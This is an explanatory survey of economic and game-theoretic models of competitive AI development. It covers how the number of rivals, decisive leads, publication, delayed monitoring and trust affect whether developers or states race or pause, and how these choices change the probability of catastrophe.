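Gan's developers race through a takeoff period, which begins with an AI that automates machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer has its own computing power, which doubles every six months. Each uses 5% of this power for safety research, a fixed share that it chooses for capability research, and the rest to serve customers.

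Danger builds up as a cumulative hazard. A hazard of 1% a month for a year adds up to 0.12, which means about an 11% chance of disaster. Slowing down lowers this total by giving safety researchers more time to learn before each step in capability, but raises it because the developer spends longer running systems that are already dangerous. Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the net reduction in cumulative hazard from one more month of delay. If developers use half their computing power for capability research, a month's extra safety knowledge removes 10.8% and the longer exposure adds back 2.6%, so V is a little over 8% a month. If safety researchers learned nothing during the delay, V would be negative and nobody would have a reason to slow down.

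A developer's expected payoff is

e^(−H) · e^(−rT) · (Πp + B).

H is the cumulative hazard from all developers, because a disaster at any of them destroys everything they all stand to gain. T is the month in which this developer completes the takeoff, and r is its monthly discount rate. The developer wins a commercial prize Π with probability p, and has a business worth B whether or not it wins.

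Suppose a common rule makes all N developers finish a month later. H falls by V, everyone waits a month longer for the payoff, and nobody's chance of winning changes. The delay is worthwhile as long as V is greater than r, so the best common speed is the one at which

V = r.

If only one developer delays, H falls by just V/N, since Gan assumes that each contributes one Nth of the hazard. The developer still bears the whole cost of waiting, r. Even if speed had no effect on who won the prize, it would therefore stop slowing down at V/N = r, or

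V = Nr.

In the race itself, delay also costs the developer some of its chance of winning. Each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ, where κ (kappa) measures how decisive a lead is. This is Hirshleifer's difference rule with arrival dates in place of effort. Among N equal rivals, a month's delay lowers the developer's chance of winning by about κ(N − 1)/N², which reduces its expected payoff by a fraction κ(N − 1)π/N. Here π is the prize as a share of everything the developers stand to gain, Π/(Π + NB), and has nothing to do with Polborn's π. The developer stops slowing down when V/N equals r plus this loss, which gives

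V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Gan's main example has three developers, a discount rate of 0.25% a month, a κ of 7.5% a month and a π of one half. With this κ, a developer a year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other has a 55% chance of winning, compared with one in three when all three are level.

| | V at which developers stop slowing down | Computing power used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of disaster |
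|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25% a month | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Separate choices, prize doesn't depend on speed | 0.75% a month | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Race for the prize | 8.3% a month | 50% | 18 months | 75% |

The best common rule comes close to halting research and waiting for computing power to grow. It looks attractive partly because each month of waiting lowers the developers' payoff by only 0.25%. The payoff leaves out what they earn from customers during the takeoff and the benefit to other people of getting better AI sooner. If a common rule could delay the end of the takeoff by at most 12 months, the best one would allow 7.7% of computing power for capability research, and the probability of disaster would be 47%.

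### From two developers to five

Adding developers to Gan's example shifts the outcome from an interior equilibrium to a race to the maximum. Safety research always takes 5% of a developer's computing power, so capability research can take at most 95%.

| Developers | V needed to accept a month's delay | Computing power used for capability research | Length of takeoff | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
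| 2 | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

With four developers, each would accept a month's delay only if it lowered the cumulative hazard by at least 10.6%, and a month's delay never lowers it that much, even when all four race at full speed. A fifth developer would make each of them willing to go faster, but they have no more computing power to use. Making a lead more decisive can have the same effect as adding rivals. If κ were twice as high, three developers would also use 95%, and if it were half as high, they would use only 8%.

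Each newcomer raises the required V because there is one more rival to take the prize from and because each developer takes into account a smaller part of the hazard it creates. The second effect follows from Gan's assumption that the industry's total hazard at a given speed does not depend on the number of developers. Under this assumption, when a fourth developer joins, research at each of the other three becomes a quarter less dangerous, which is hard to believe if each developer could lose control of its own system.

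Gan therefore also considers a version in which each developer always contributes as much hazard as it would in a race of three. The required V is then 7.5% with two developers, 8.3% with three, 8.0% with four and 7.5% with five. A fourth or fifth developer now makes the others slow down, because each has a smaller chance of winning a prize that hasn't grown. The total risk still rises in every case Gan calculates, because more developers could cause a disaster.

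### How much the contest explains

The 75% probability of disaster in the race is an assumption. Gan takes it, along with the 18-month takeoff and the three companies, from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for regulation. The AI Futures Project offers these numbers "for the sake of example". Gan also assumes that racing developers use 50% of their computing power for capability research, and then chooses κ so that the model produces the 75% probability.

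We therefore can't conclude from the model that developers would use 50%, or that a lead is as decisive as a κ of 7.5% implies. If they do use 50%, and a month of delay would lower the hazard by 8.3%, then impatience and shared danger explain only 0.75%. Gan attributes the remaining 7.5% to the contest, but developers could also be racing because they think the danger is much smaller. If they believed that a full-speed takeoff had less than about a 12% chance of disaster, impatience and shared danger alone would push them past 50%. In surveys that Gan cites, AI researchers' median estimate is 5 to 10%, though these aren't estimates for a full-speed takeoff, which is probably more dangerous than other paths.

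Even if we accept the assumptions, how much of the extra risk we attribute to the contest depends on which cause we remove first. Racing raises the probability of disaster to 75%, which is 69 percentage points higher than under a common rule. If speed stopped affecting who won the prize, the probability would fall to 12%, closing 91% of the gap. But if each developer first had to count all the hazard that its own research adds, instead of a third of it, the probability would fall to 33%, and removing the contest after that would close only 39% of the original gap.

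The two results differ because each cause makes the other stronger. A developer that counts only a third of the hazard needs three times as large a reduction in it before giving up a given advantage, such as a better chance of the prize. Gan's average over the two orders is 65%. If the probability of disaster at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the contest closes 69% or 20% of the gap, depending on the order, and the average falls to 44%.

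Developers respond to more safety research by going faster, which offsets part of its benefit. If every developer had to use 25% of its computing power for safety instead of 5%, racing developers would put all the remaining 75% into capability research. The probability of disaster would fall from 75% to 54%, compared with 4% under a common rule with the same safety research. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, commits them to internal controls and outside audits but doesn't limit their speed. Gan concludes that, in the model, the accord can lower the risk without slowing the race.

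### If every developer published its findings

In Gan's model, open research can do as much good as a common rule, although people often worry that it helps rivals catch up and makes a race more dangerous. If every developer published all its capability findings immediately, all would work from the same frontier, and each would have the same chance of the prize however much research it did.

Publication also changes how much of the hazard a developer takes into account. When one of three developers does enough extra research to bring its own system forward by a month, its findings bring everyone's forward by only a third of a month. The developer gains r/3 from finishing sooner and loses V/3 from the extra hazard. The gain and loss are equal when V = r, as under a common rule. Developers then use an average of 0.06% of their computing power for capability research, compared with 0.33% if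 they kept their findings private and speed didn't affect the prize.

Gan notes that real publication would fall short of this. If developers published after a delay, each new finding would give its owner a temporary lead. Developers could also keep some research private, and foreign rivals outside the arrangement could use whatever the others published. A partly open industry might race harder than a closed one, because leaks keep rivals level, as in Aghion and his co-authors' model of imitation. Gan also models only the risk that developers lose control of their own AI. The model leaves out the risk that people use published findings to cause harm, which is one of the main objections to publishing them.

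The AI Futures Project proposes a narrower use of the same incentive. It would require developers to use perhaps 25% of their computing power for safety research and to publish nearly all of the code and results. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, but a developer that used this computing power for capability would share the benefit with all its competitors while supplying all the computing power itself. The AI Futures Project would start with a minimum of about 5%, in case developers still found ways to use it for capability. It also warns that developers might avoid testing safety methods on their best systems if this would reveal how those systems work.

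### Why the models disagree about more rivals

The models disagree partly because "one more rival" means something different in each of them.

| Model | What causes the danger | What an extra developer changes | Effect on the risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | The winner's carelessness | One more team of random skill | Usually rises |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Too little spending on safety | Splits the same resources more ways | Rises |
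| Gan, main version | Every developer's research, averaged | Brings its own computing power | Rises until all reach the limit |
| Gan, fixed hazard for each developer | Every developer's research, added up | Brings its own computing power and its own hazard | Rises, though each may slow down |
| Polborn | The most advanced system only | One more contender for the same prize | Falls if danger keeps growing with capability |

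The effect of the number of developers on their speed depends largely on how much danger each one adds by going faster. In Polborn's model, a developer that goes beyond the others raises the danger for everyone by the full amount, however many rivals it has. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), which models two firms that can stop at any time, the danger also depends only on the most advanced technology. In Gan's main version, a developer in a race of five adds only a fifth of the danger that a single developer would add at the same speed, so it has less reason to hold back.

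If we change only this assumption in Gan's model, so that each developer counts all the hazard its own research adds, a developer would accept a month's delay at a V of 2.5% with two developers, 2.75% with three, 2.7% with four and 2.5% with five. The steep rise from 5.0% to 12.5% disappears. Most of Gan's result about the number of rivals therefore comes from how the developers share the hazard, even though the contest makes them race so hard.

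It also matters whether a model measures each developer or the whole industry. In Gan's version with a fixed hazard for each developer, each may slow down as developers are added while the industry as a whole becomes more dangerous. Individual effort and the industry's speed also move in opposite directions in Loury's patent race, though not in Lee and Wilde's.

Rivals can also learn from one another's mistakes if a disaster isn't final. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms that can deploy an AI system immediately or test it privately first. An unsafe system can cause great harm once deployed, but the firm can then withdraw it. Deploying first brings a larger share of the market, which can lead both firms to deploy too early. However, if their systems are similar and private tests are unreliable, each may prefer to let the other deploy first and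 learn from the result. Both may then wait even when they would earn more in total by deploying immediately.

Choi and colleagues find that as a system becomes more likely to be unsafe, two competing firms go from deploying it too early to deploying it too late, compared with the timing that would maximise their joint profit. Once the danger is high enough, neither firm deploys early, whether they compete or cooperate. These results may apply to faults that a company can notice and correct, but they give little reassurance about an irreversible disaster.

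A merger between two of three leading developers would have different effects in different models. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues would expect the merged company to move resources from speed to safety. In Gan's example, going from three developers to two lowers the probability of disaster from 75% to 53%, but Gan doesn't consider a merged company with twice as many chips as its rival. In Polborn's model, the two remaining companies would be willing to stop only at a more dangerous level than before. A regulator would need to know whether each company could cause a disaster by itself or the danger came only from the most advanced system, because the merger would remove a separate source of danger only in the first case.

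## Whether rivals stop when they can see each other stop

In most of the disaster models so far, developers choose once and can't respond to what a rival does. Real developers can sometimes watch a rival slow down and then decide whether to follow. A developer has more reason to stop if it expects its rival to follow.

### Stopping for good

*Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, models two firms that advance at the same steady speed until each stops for good. A firm's profits rise with its own capability and fall with its rival's. While either firm is still developing, a disaster may end both firms' profits forever. As in Polborn's model, the danger depends only on the more advanced technology. The danger comes from developing the technology rather than using it, so it ends once both firms have stopped.

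To decide whether to go on, a firm compares its proportional gain with the hazard. Suppose another month of development would permanently raise its profits by 3% but carries a 2% chance of disaster. Its expected future profits would be multiplied by 1.03 × 0.98, or about 1.01, so it goes on. It stops when the hazard reaches the proportional gain. The discount rate and the scale of profits don't affect the decision, because the gain and the risk apply to the same stream of future profits. If every profit doubled, the firms would stop at the same level, whereas doubling a fixed prize doubles what rivals spend on it under proportional shares.

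If both firms see immediately when the other stops, the frontier can't go beyond a certain ceiling. This ceiling is the capability level at which a firm tied with its rival would stop if it knew the rival had stopped too. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and also stop, so neither needs to go further for fear of being left behind. Below the ceiling, a firm can't expect its rival to follow, because the rival would take the chance to pull ahead.

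The model also has a floor, the level at which a firm would stop if its rival had developed nothing. A more advanced rival can only make further progress more valuable, so at least one firm always reaches the floor.

### A contest with a rising hazard

In one of the paper's examples, a firm with capability x and a rival at y earns e^(βx) times its share of the market, which is

e^(γx)/(e^(γx) + e^(γy)).

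Here β measures how fast the value of the market to a firm grows with its own capability, and γ measures how much a lead counts, like k in Hirshleifer's difference rule. When the firms are level, a small step raises profits at a rate of β + γ/2. If the hazard at capability t is λ₀e^(κt), the ceiling is

ln((β + γ/2)/λ₀)/κ.

At the floor, the rival is still at zero, so the condition is β + γ/(e^(γt) + 1) = λ₀e^(κt). With β = 0.3, λ₀ = 0.2 and κ = 0.4, the results are:

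| γ | Floor | Ceiling | Probability of disaster by the floor | Probability of disaster by the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 22% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 1.95 | 2.53 | 45% | 58% |
| 1 | 1.91 | 3.47 | 44% | 78% |
| 2 | 1.60 | 4.68 | 36% | 94% |

When relative position doesn't matter, both firms stop at 1.01. As a lead becomes more valuable, the ceiling keeps rising, but the floor rises and then falls. If γ is high, a firm far ahead of a rival at zero already has nearly the whole market, so it gains little by going further.

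If the two firms could commit to stopping together, they would both stop at 1.01 whatever γ is, because neither gains market share when both advance. If never starting is worth 100 to each firm, then with γ at 1 and a discount rate of 10%, stopping at 1.01 is worth 105 and stopping at the ceiling is worth about 73. Yet *Racing to Ruin* finds that both firms go to the ceiling in an equilibrium where one is expected to stop first. When γ is above about 1.8, the firms in that equilibrium stop at different levels, both below the ceiling.

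The gap between floor and ceiling can be narrower. In another example, capability lowers the production costs of two firms selling the same product, and the floor is 0.51 and the ceiling 0.59. These firms stop sooner in a larger market because they already earn good margins there, so a further cut in costs raises their profits by a smaller percentage.

These interior stopping points depend on the hazard rising to match the gain. In the market-share example, the gain for tied firms is constant, so a constant hazard never rises to meet it. With γ at 1, the ceiling is zero if the hazard is 0.8 or higher, and there is no ceiling if it is lower. If the hazard is below β (0.3 here), both firms race forever in every equilibrium.

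### When news of a stop arrives late

If a firm learns only after a delay that its rival has stopped, the firm that stops first falls behind in the meantime and still faces the danger from its rival's research. If the delay is long enough, neither firm may be willing to stop first.

*Racing to Ruin* illustrates this with an example of two firms that would both stop at once if each could see the other do so. If one unit of time in the example is a year, a firm's own development raises its profits at a rate of 50% a year, and its rival's development lowers them at 25% a year. The discount rate is 10% a year, and racing leads to disaster after a year on average. If both firms stop now, each can expect 10 times its current annual profit. If both race forever, each can expect 1.18 times. A firm that stops alone, and whose rival never notices, can expect 0.74 times.

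With an average delay of a year, stopping first is worth 4.68, so a firm facing an endless race would rather stop. Endless racing becomes an equilibrium only when the average delay exceeds

(1 − 0.5 + 0.25)/(0.1 × 0.5) = 15 years.

Both firms stopping at once also remains an equilibrium. The 15-year limit on the delay depends on how patient the firms are and how dangerous the race is. It assumes a discount rate of 10% a year and a hazard of 100% a year. With a discount rate of 50%, the limit falls to 3 years. With the original discount rate but a hazard of 60%, it falls to 7 years. A less dangerous technology makes this kind of cooperation harder because the firms lose less by racing.

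Even when firms learn of each other's stops quickly enough to rule out endless racing, each would rather stop second, because it gains a small lead before it learns that its rival has stopped. Both firms may therefore race past the ceiling while each waits for the other to stop. But if the delay is short, a firm gains little by holding out, and every moment of joint racing puts both firms' profits at risk. Under some further conditions, the average overshoot is at most roughly proportional to the delay.

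### When a rival might never stop

A firm may also doubt that its rival would follow if it stopped. *Racing to Ruin* adds a chance that each firm is a type that never stops. It defines trust as the probability a firm assigns to its rival being a rational type, which stops when stopping is in its interest.

Trust then divides into three zones. In the example with a disaster after a year of racing on average, suppose news of a stop takes two years on average:

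- Below about 9% trust, every equilibrium is an endless race, so disaster is certain.
- Between about 9% and 17%, rational firms may stop together at the start, or both may race forever. Neither is willing to stop without expecting the other to stop at the same moment.
- Above about 17%, stopping first is worthwhile if the rival would otherwise race forever. Two rational firms may still race forever, but the probability of this falls quickly as trust rises. At 50% trust, it is at most 4.4%.

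These thresholds are low because the firms have a lot to lose by racing. If the hazard and the effects of development on profits were all a tenth as large, the middle zone would disappear, and the firms would race endlessly in every equilibrium unless trust exceeded about 33%.

A partial improvement in monitoring could undermine an agreement that depends on both firms stopping at the same time. Suppose trust is just over 8% in the original example. If news that a rival has stopped takes three years on average to arrive, the firms can agree to stop together, because a firm that kept racing to check whether its rival had really stopped would run a large risk while it waited. With an average delay of one year, that risk is small enough that each firm prefers to wait for proof, and every equilibrium is an endless race. With a delay of six months, a firm does better by stopping first, because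 a rational rival would respond so quickly.

### Slowing down instead of stopping

A company that stops training new models can usually start again. *Racing to Ruin* notes that its ceiling no longer holds if stopping is reversible. The threat of resuming could sustain a race beyond the ceiling or help firms stop well below it.

In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when profit-seeking firms would pace development without government intervention, as several laboratory heads had recently urged. They model two firms, each of which can choose any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed) and change it at any time. Safety work advances at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more advanced firm is at or below the level that safety work has reached. Above that level, the hazard may rise with the distance, and it continues during a pause until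 safety work catches up.

They compare two patterns of behaviour:

- In the racing profile, both firms always go at full speed.
- In the pacing profile, a firm that is behind races to catch up, while the leader may race for a while but then waits if waiting pays. Firms that are level at the safety threshold advance together at speed g. If they are slightly above it, they pause, and if they are far above it, they race.

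Which of these is an equilibrium depends on the effective hazard, the constant hazard that would make racing from the safety threshold worth as much to a firm as it is under the actual hazard. Let u be the rate at which a firm's own development at full speed raises its profits, and w the rate at which its rival's lowers them. Fudenberg and Koh find three regions:

- If the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(u − w), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
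- If it is between (1 − g)(u − w) and (1 − g)u, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If it is above (1 − g)u, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not.

Racing at full speed instead of pacing at g adds 1 − g to a firm's yearly progress. If both firms race, each gains at a rate of (1 − g)(u − w), because the rival's extra progress offsets part of the benefit. A firm whose rival will race regardless compares the hazard with the full gain from its own extra progress, (1 − g)u. In the middle region, each firm would rather both paced than both raced, but neither wants to pace against a rival that will always race.

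If we treat a tenth of the time unit in one of the paper's illustrations as a year, then u is 20% a year, w is 10%, the discount rate is 30%, and g is one half. The cutoffs are 5% and 10% a year. Suppose one firm is at the safety threshold and its rival is behind by a year's progress at full speed. If the leader slows to g, the rival catches up in two years. The table gives the leader's expected payoff, in years of its current profit, if the hazard is constant above the threshold.

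| Hazard per year | Both race from now on | Leader slows for two years, then both pace | Leader slows for two years, then both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4.17 | 3.70 | 3.79 |
| 9% | 3.45 | 3.70 | 3.40 |
| 11% | 3.23 | 3.70 | 3.27 |

At 9%, the leader slows down only if it expects its rival to pace after catching up. At 11%, the leader benefits from slowing down for two years even if the rival never slows, because the safe period is worth more than the lead it gives up.

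If firms advance only as fast as safety work does, they are in an interior equilibrium in speed, meaning that they choose to go slower than they could. The frontier still keeps rising under this arrangement.

Pacing also has to start early. At a hazard of 9%, firms that are level would wait at most about 15 months for safety work to catch up. If they were already further ahead of safety work than that, they would race forever, even though they would have paced if they had started at the threshold. The third region therefore doesn't guarantee safety.

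Faster safety work favours pacing, partly because rivals then gain less by racing. If g rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs would fall to 2% and 4%, and a hazard of 9% would be enough to rule out the racing profile. The effect is weaker if the hazard starts at zero and grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, because faster safety work then also makes racing less dangerous. In that case, Fudenberg and Koh find that racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety work moves at almost full speed.

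In the middle region, firms can also sustain pacing through the threat that both will race forever if either departs from it. But when firms are patient enough, some equilibria with more elaborate agreements involve risky development and give both firms more than pacing does. In the example, a discount rate of 12% and a hazard of 7% would meet the condition. The best outcome for two cooperating firms may therefore expose other people to a disaster.

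### Capability that rivals cannot see

AI companies often develop models well before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it, and assume that a firm sees its rival's progress only at deployment. A firm that secretly speeds up therefore builds a lead before its rival can respond. With g at one half, a one-year lag lets it gain a lead worth six months of development at full speed, which the rival can't close if both then race.

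In the earlier example with a constant hazard, the longest lag at which pacing remains an equilibrium is:

| Hazard per year | Longest lag |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Pacing fails at any lag |
| 6% | About 11 months |
| 7% | About 2 years |
| 9% | About 6 years |
| 10% or more | Pacing holds at any lag |

Secrecy thus matters most when the firms gain only slightly from pacing. If the danger is great enough, a firm paces even when it could cheat unseen, because a lead isn't worth the extra risk.

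Fudenberg and Koh suggest that a firm could benefit from committing to reveal its internal progress, for instance through an embedded evaluator such as METR, an organisation that tests AI models. For this to work as their model describes, the evaluator's findings would have to reach rivals quickly. An evaluator that reported only to the company's own board would not shorten the lag before rivals learn of the firm's progress.

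In this version, an undeployed model can't cause a disaster. If developers could lose control of a system during training or internal use, secret racing would be dangerous before anyone outside knew about it. It would also be less attractive to the firm, which would bear the risk before earning anything from the new capability.

### When knowing more makes a race worse

In these two papers, knowing what a rival is doing mostly helps because each firm can respond. But knowing how capable a rival is can be harmful. In the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues, states choose their safety level only once, so neither can reward the other for restraint, and states that learn they are closely matched cut safety.

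Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, with skills between 0 and 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, races are more dangerous when states know each other's skill than when they know only their own, once k, the decisiveness of the race, exceeds about 6. At that value, a lead of 0.1 gives the leader about a 65% chance of winning. As races become less decisive, closely matched states that know each other's skill quickly choose more safety, while states that know only their own skill change their behaviour more slowly.

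Two historical cases illustrate the model. In October 1957, the Soviet Union openly launched Sputnik, and the United States, which was close behind, sped up its own programme and launched a satellite four months later. South Africa, by contrast, built six nuclear weapons in secret by 1990 without setting off a race.

Secrecy seems instead to have intensified the race to build long-range missiles. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. By the time the Americans learned the truth in 1961, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965, the United States had more than 1,000. Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that credible disclosure might have prevented this race. However, false claims caused the race as well as secrecy, and the Americans kept building after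 they learned the truth. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate the model, so the cases don't test how often disclosure calms a race.

Information about whether an AI developer has slowed down calls for a different policy from information about how capable its models are. Rivals who learn that a developer has paused a training run can pause too, but learning that its best model is only slightly ahead may encourage them to try to catch up. An evaluator could report whether a company was keeping to an agreed pace without revealing exactly how capable its systems were, although rivals might be able to infer that from the report.

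### How far the results depend on the assumptions

*Racing to Ruin* notes that its argument for a ceiling extends to more than two firms. In the market-share example with γ at 1, applying the same rule to five firms instead of two raises the ceiling from 3.47 to 4.26. But in Polborn's model, more rivals usually make the safest equilibrium safer. The models differ because Polborn's players lose a fixed amount in a disaster however many rivals they have, while the firms in *Racing to Ruin* lose only their own profits, which are smaller in a crowded market. In the two-firm case, if each firm also counted harm to others equal to the whole value of its business, the ceiling would fall from 3.47 to 1.73.

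Neither paper includes a direct cost of development. Adding one to the two-firm example lowers the ceiling modestly. If each firm had to spend half its profits on development for as long as it continued, the ceiling would fall from 3.47 to 3.30. If each had to spend twice its profits, the ceiling would fall to 2.75. Firms compare a temporary expense with a permanent gain in profits, so cost restrains them much more if they are impatient or short of money.

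Whether stopping ends the danger matters more. If the risk lasts as long as the technology exists, a firm can't escape it by stopping, so it weighs its gain from continuing only against the added risk. According to *Racing to Ruin*, it then stops when its proportional gain falls to λ′/(r + λ), where λ is the current hazard, λ′ is how fast the hazard is rising and r is the discount rate. In the example, this threshold is always below 0.4, while tied firms with γ at 1 gain 0.8, so they never choose to stop. A higher constant background risk would prolong the race, because firms that already expect a disaster have less to lose. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* avoids this result because, in its model, safety work eventually removes the danger from existing systems.

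Both papers also assume that firms know the hazard and agree about it. Suppose one firm in the two-firm example estimates the hazard at half its rival's figure. If the more cautious firm stopped for good at 3.47, the other would continue to about 4.4. By the cautious firm's estimate, that would raise the total probability of disaster from 78% to 91%. The cautious firm may therefore struggle to tell an optimistic rival from one that never stops, and monitoring wouldn't settle their disagreement about the hazard.

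Developers who wait may also learn how dangerous a technology is or how to make it safer. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) study when states deploy a technology before learning how to minimise its risks. They find that if the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the trailing state isn't very capable, the trailing state doesn't use the risky technology unless it catches up.

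*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* assumes that safety work advances at the same rate whatever the firms do. If safety researchers need new frontier models to make progress, slower development could also slow their work. Slower safety work means a lower g, which raises both cutoffs, so the firms would be willing to pace only if the hazard were greater.

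## Two states that can only race or pause

The firms in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* can choose any speed and change it once they see what a rival does. Arguments about the United States and China often rely on a much simpler game, in which each state decides once whether to race or pause, without seeing the other's choice. The result depends on how each state ranks four outcomes: racing alone, both pausing, both racing, and pausing alone.

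### Prisoner's dilemma, stag hunt and chicken

The table gives one state's payoffs in three such games. The other state's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

| Game | Own choice | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Pause | 60 | 34 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Race | 66 | 50 |
| Stag hunt | Pause | 60 | 14 |
| Stag hunt | Race | 46 | 30 |
| Chicken | Pause | 60 | 39 |
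| Chicken | Race | 71 | 30 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a state likes racing alone best, then both pausing, then both racing, and pausing alone least. Each state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so the only equilibrium is for both to race. This ranking applies if a state would break an agreement to pause even when sure that its rival would comply.

The stag hunt takes its name from hunters who can catch a stag only if they work together. In this game, each state's favorite outcome is that both pause, followed by racing alone, then both racing, and finally pausing alone. The game has two equilibria, one where both states pause and one where both race, because each state wants to do what the other does. The ranking fits states that fear disaster too much to race alone but would rather race than let a rival race unopposed.

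In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. In the AI version, each state likes racing alone best, then both pausing, then pausing alone, and both racing least. In equilibrium, either one state races and the other pauses, or both randomise, each racing 55% of the time in this example. Chicken applies if two racing states are so much more dangerous than one that a state would rather fall behind than race too.

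*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of scenarios for testing AI models, treats capability races as prisoner's dilemmas, brinkmanship as chicken, and the adoption of safe practices as a stag hunt. But a capability race can be any of these games, or even a Deadlock, in which each player would rather both race than both hold back. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that single rounds of their AI race experiment are Deadlocks. Over the whole race, playing Safe is better for the pair only when the maximum risk of a setback exceeds about 13%.

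### RAND's prisoner's dilemma

All the numbers in the table come from variants of one model in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025). Each of two countries chooses either a baseline speed or an accelerated one that neglects safety, so "pausing" here only means not accelerating. Exactly one country will build AGI and receive a payoff of A, while the other receives B. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents risks such as misuse, loss of control and war.

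Against a rival at baseline speed, accelerating improves a country's chance of being first by 0.5 − x. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if this is worth more than it costs:

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

If c is larger, the game is a stag hunt. With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, the left side is 16. In the table, c is 10 in the first game and 30 in the second.

Both countries accelerating is an equilibrium however high c is. Once its rival accelerates, a country bears c whatever it does, so it gains 16 by accelerating too. For the same reason, everyone going to the ceiling is always an equilibrium in Polborn's model.

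Abraham and colleagues consider a game of chicken unrealistic under their assumptions, but they note that two accelerating countries might be more dangerous than one. If c is 5 when one country accelerates and 30 when both do, the payoffs match the third game in the table.

The model also assumes that the countries are alike and agree about the benefits and risks. In a repeated version, AGI may arrive in any round, and the countries earn something from AI in the meantime. Suppose these earnings are the same at both speeds, c is 10, and each country threatens to accelerate for good if the other ever does. Staying at baseline is worth 60, while accelerating first is worth 66 if AGI arrives in that round and 50 if it doesn't. The threat therefore deters acceleration as long as AGI has less than a 62.5% chance of arriving in any given round. So a prisoner's dilemma need not end in a race if each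 country can see what the other is doing. But acceleration in this model changes only who gets AGI first. If it also brought AGI closer, the rival would have less time to respond.

In another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) starts with a one-off prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in equilibrium the two countries sabotage each other. Repeating the game intensifies the competition, as do the possibility of a preemptive strike and "wonder weapons" that result from AGI breakthroughs. Root finds that cooperation could become possible once the model includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and misalignment.

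A state that is behind could sabotage its rival instead of racing or pausing. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war over apparently harmless research, since both have nuclear weapons. But they think either might take that risk if its rival's AI were clearly improving itself rapidly.

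### When one state is ahead

In Abraham and colleagues' model, the countries are equally capable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), gives one state a lead of Δ in a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance at almost all economically useful work. A state that pauses chooses a safety level of 1, and a state that races chooses 0.85, which means a 15% risk of disaster if it wins, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. Racing against a pausing rival is worth as much as an extra lead of 0.15.

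If both states choose the same speed, the leader's chance of winning follows Hirshleifer's difference rule, with 1/σ in place of k. Roussel and colleagues describe σ (sigma) as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible and what it would take. But in their formula one state always succeeds, even if both pause, so σ only determines how much a lead raises the chance of winning.

A safe win is worth 1, losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − W, and a disaster costs both states C. If W is 1 and σ is 0.1, the equilibria depend on C as follows:

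| Equilibrium | Equal states | Leader has an 88% chance at equal speed |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | C below 1.6 | C below 1.4 |
| Leader pauses, laggard races | Never | C from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Either both pause or both race | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Both pause | C above 8.9 | C above 3.6 |

Two equal states can sustain a pause once a disaster is 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good (C = 1.6). But until C reaches 8.9, each state has to trust the other to pause too. From that point, each would pause even if its rival raced.

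A clear leader pauses more readily because it will probably win anyway. The laggard has more reason to race, since racing while the leader pauses raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. A mutual pause therefore requires a higher C than between equals, but once C passes 3.6, the pause no longer depends on trust.

Either of two changes makes pausing easier. The thresholds for equal states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2 if σ is 0.2, or to about 0.8 and 5.9 if the loser keeps some of the benefits, so that W is 0.7.

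Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite open letters, opinion polls, and the safety institutes that several countries have founded since 2023. This evidence shows growing concern, but not how much weight a government would give to avoiding a disaster compared with winning. Rendall and colleagues report that the Trump administration wants to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the race.

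### Raising the probability of disaster

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher, examines how likely a disaster must be before the game changes. If both states pause, nothing happens and each gets 0. If either races, one of them builds a superintelligence, which escapes control with probability q.

Suppose winning with a controlled AI is worth 10, losing to a rival with one is worth −10, and a disaster is worth −90 to both states. A state that races alone gets an expected payoff of 10(1 − q) − 90q, where q is the probability of disaster. The last column shows how likely the rival must be to pause for pausing to be worthwhile.

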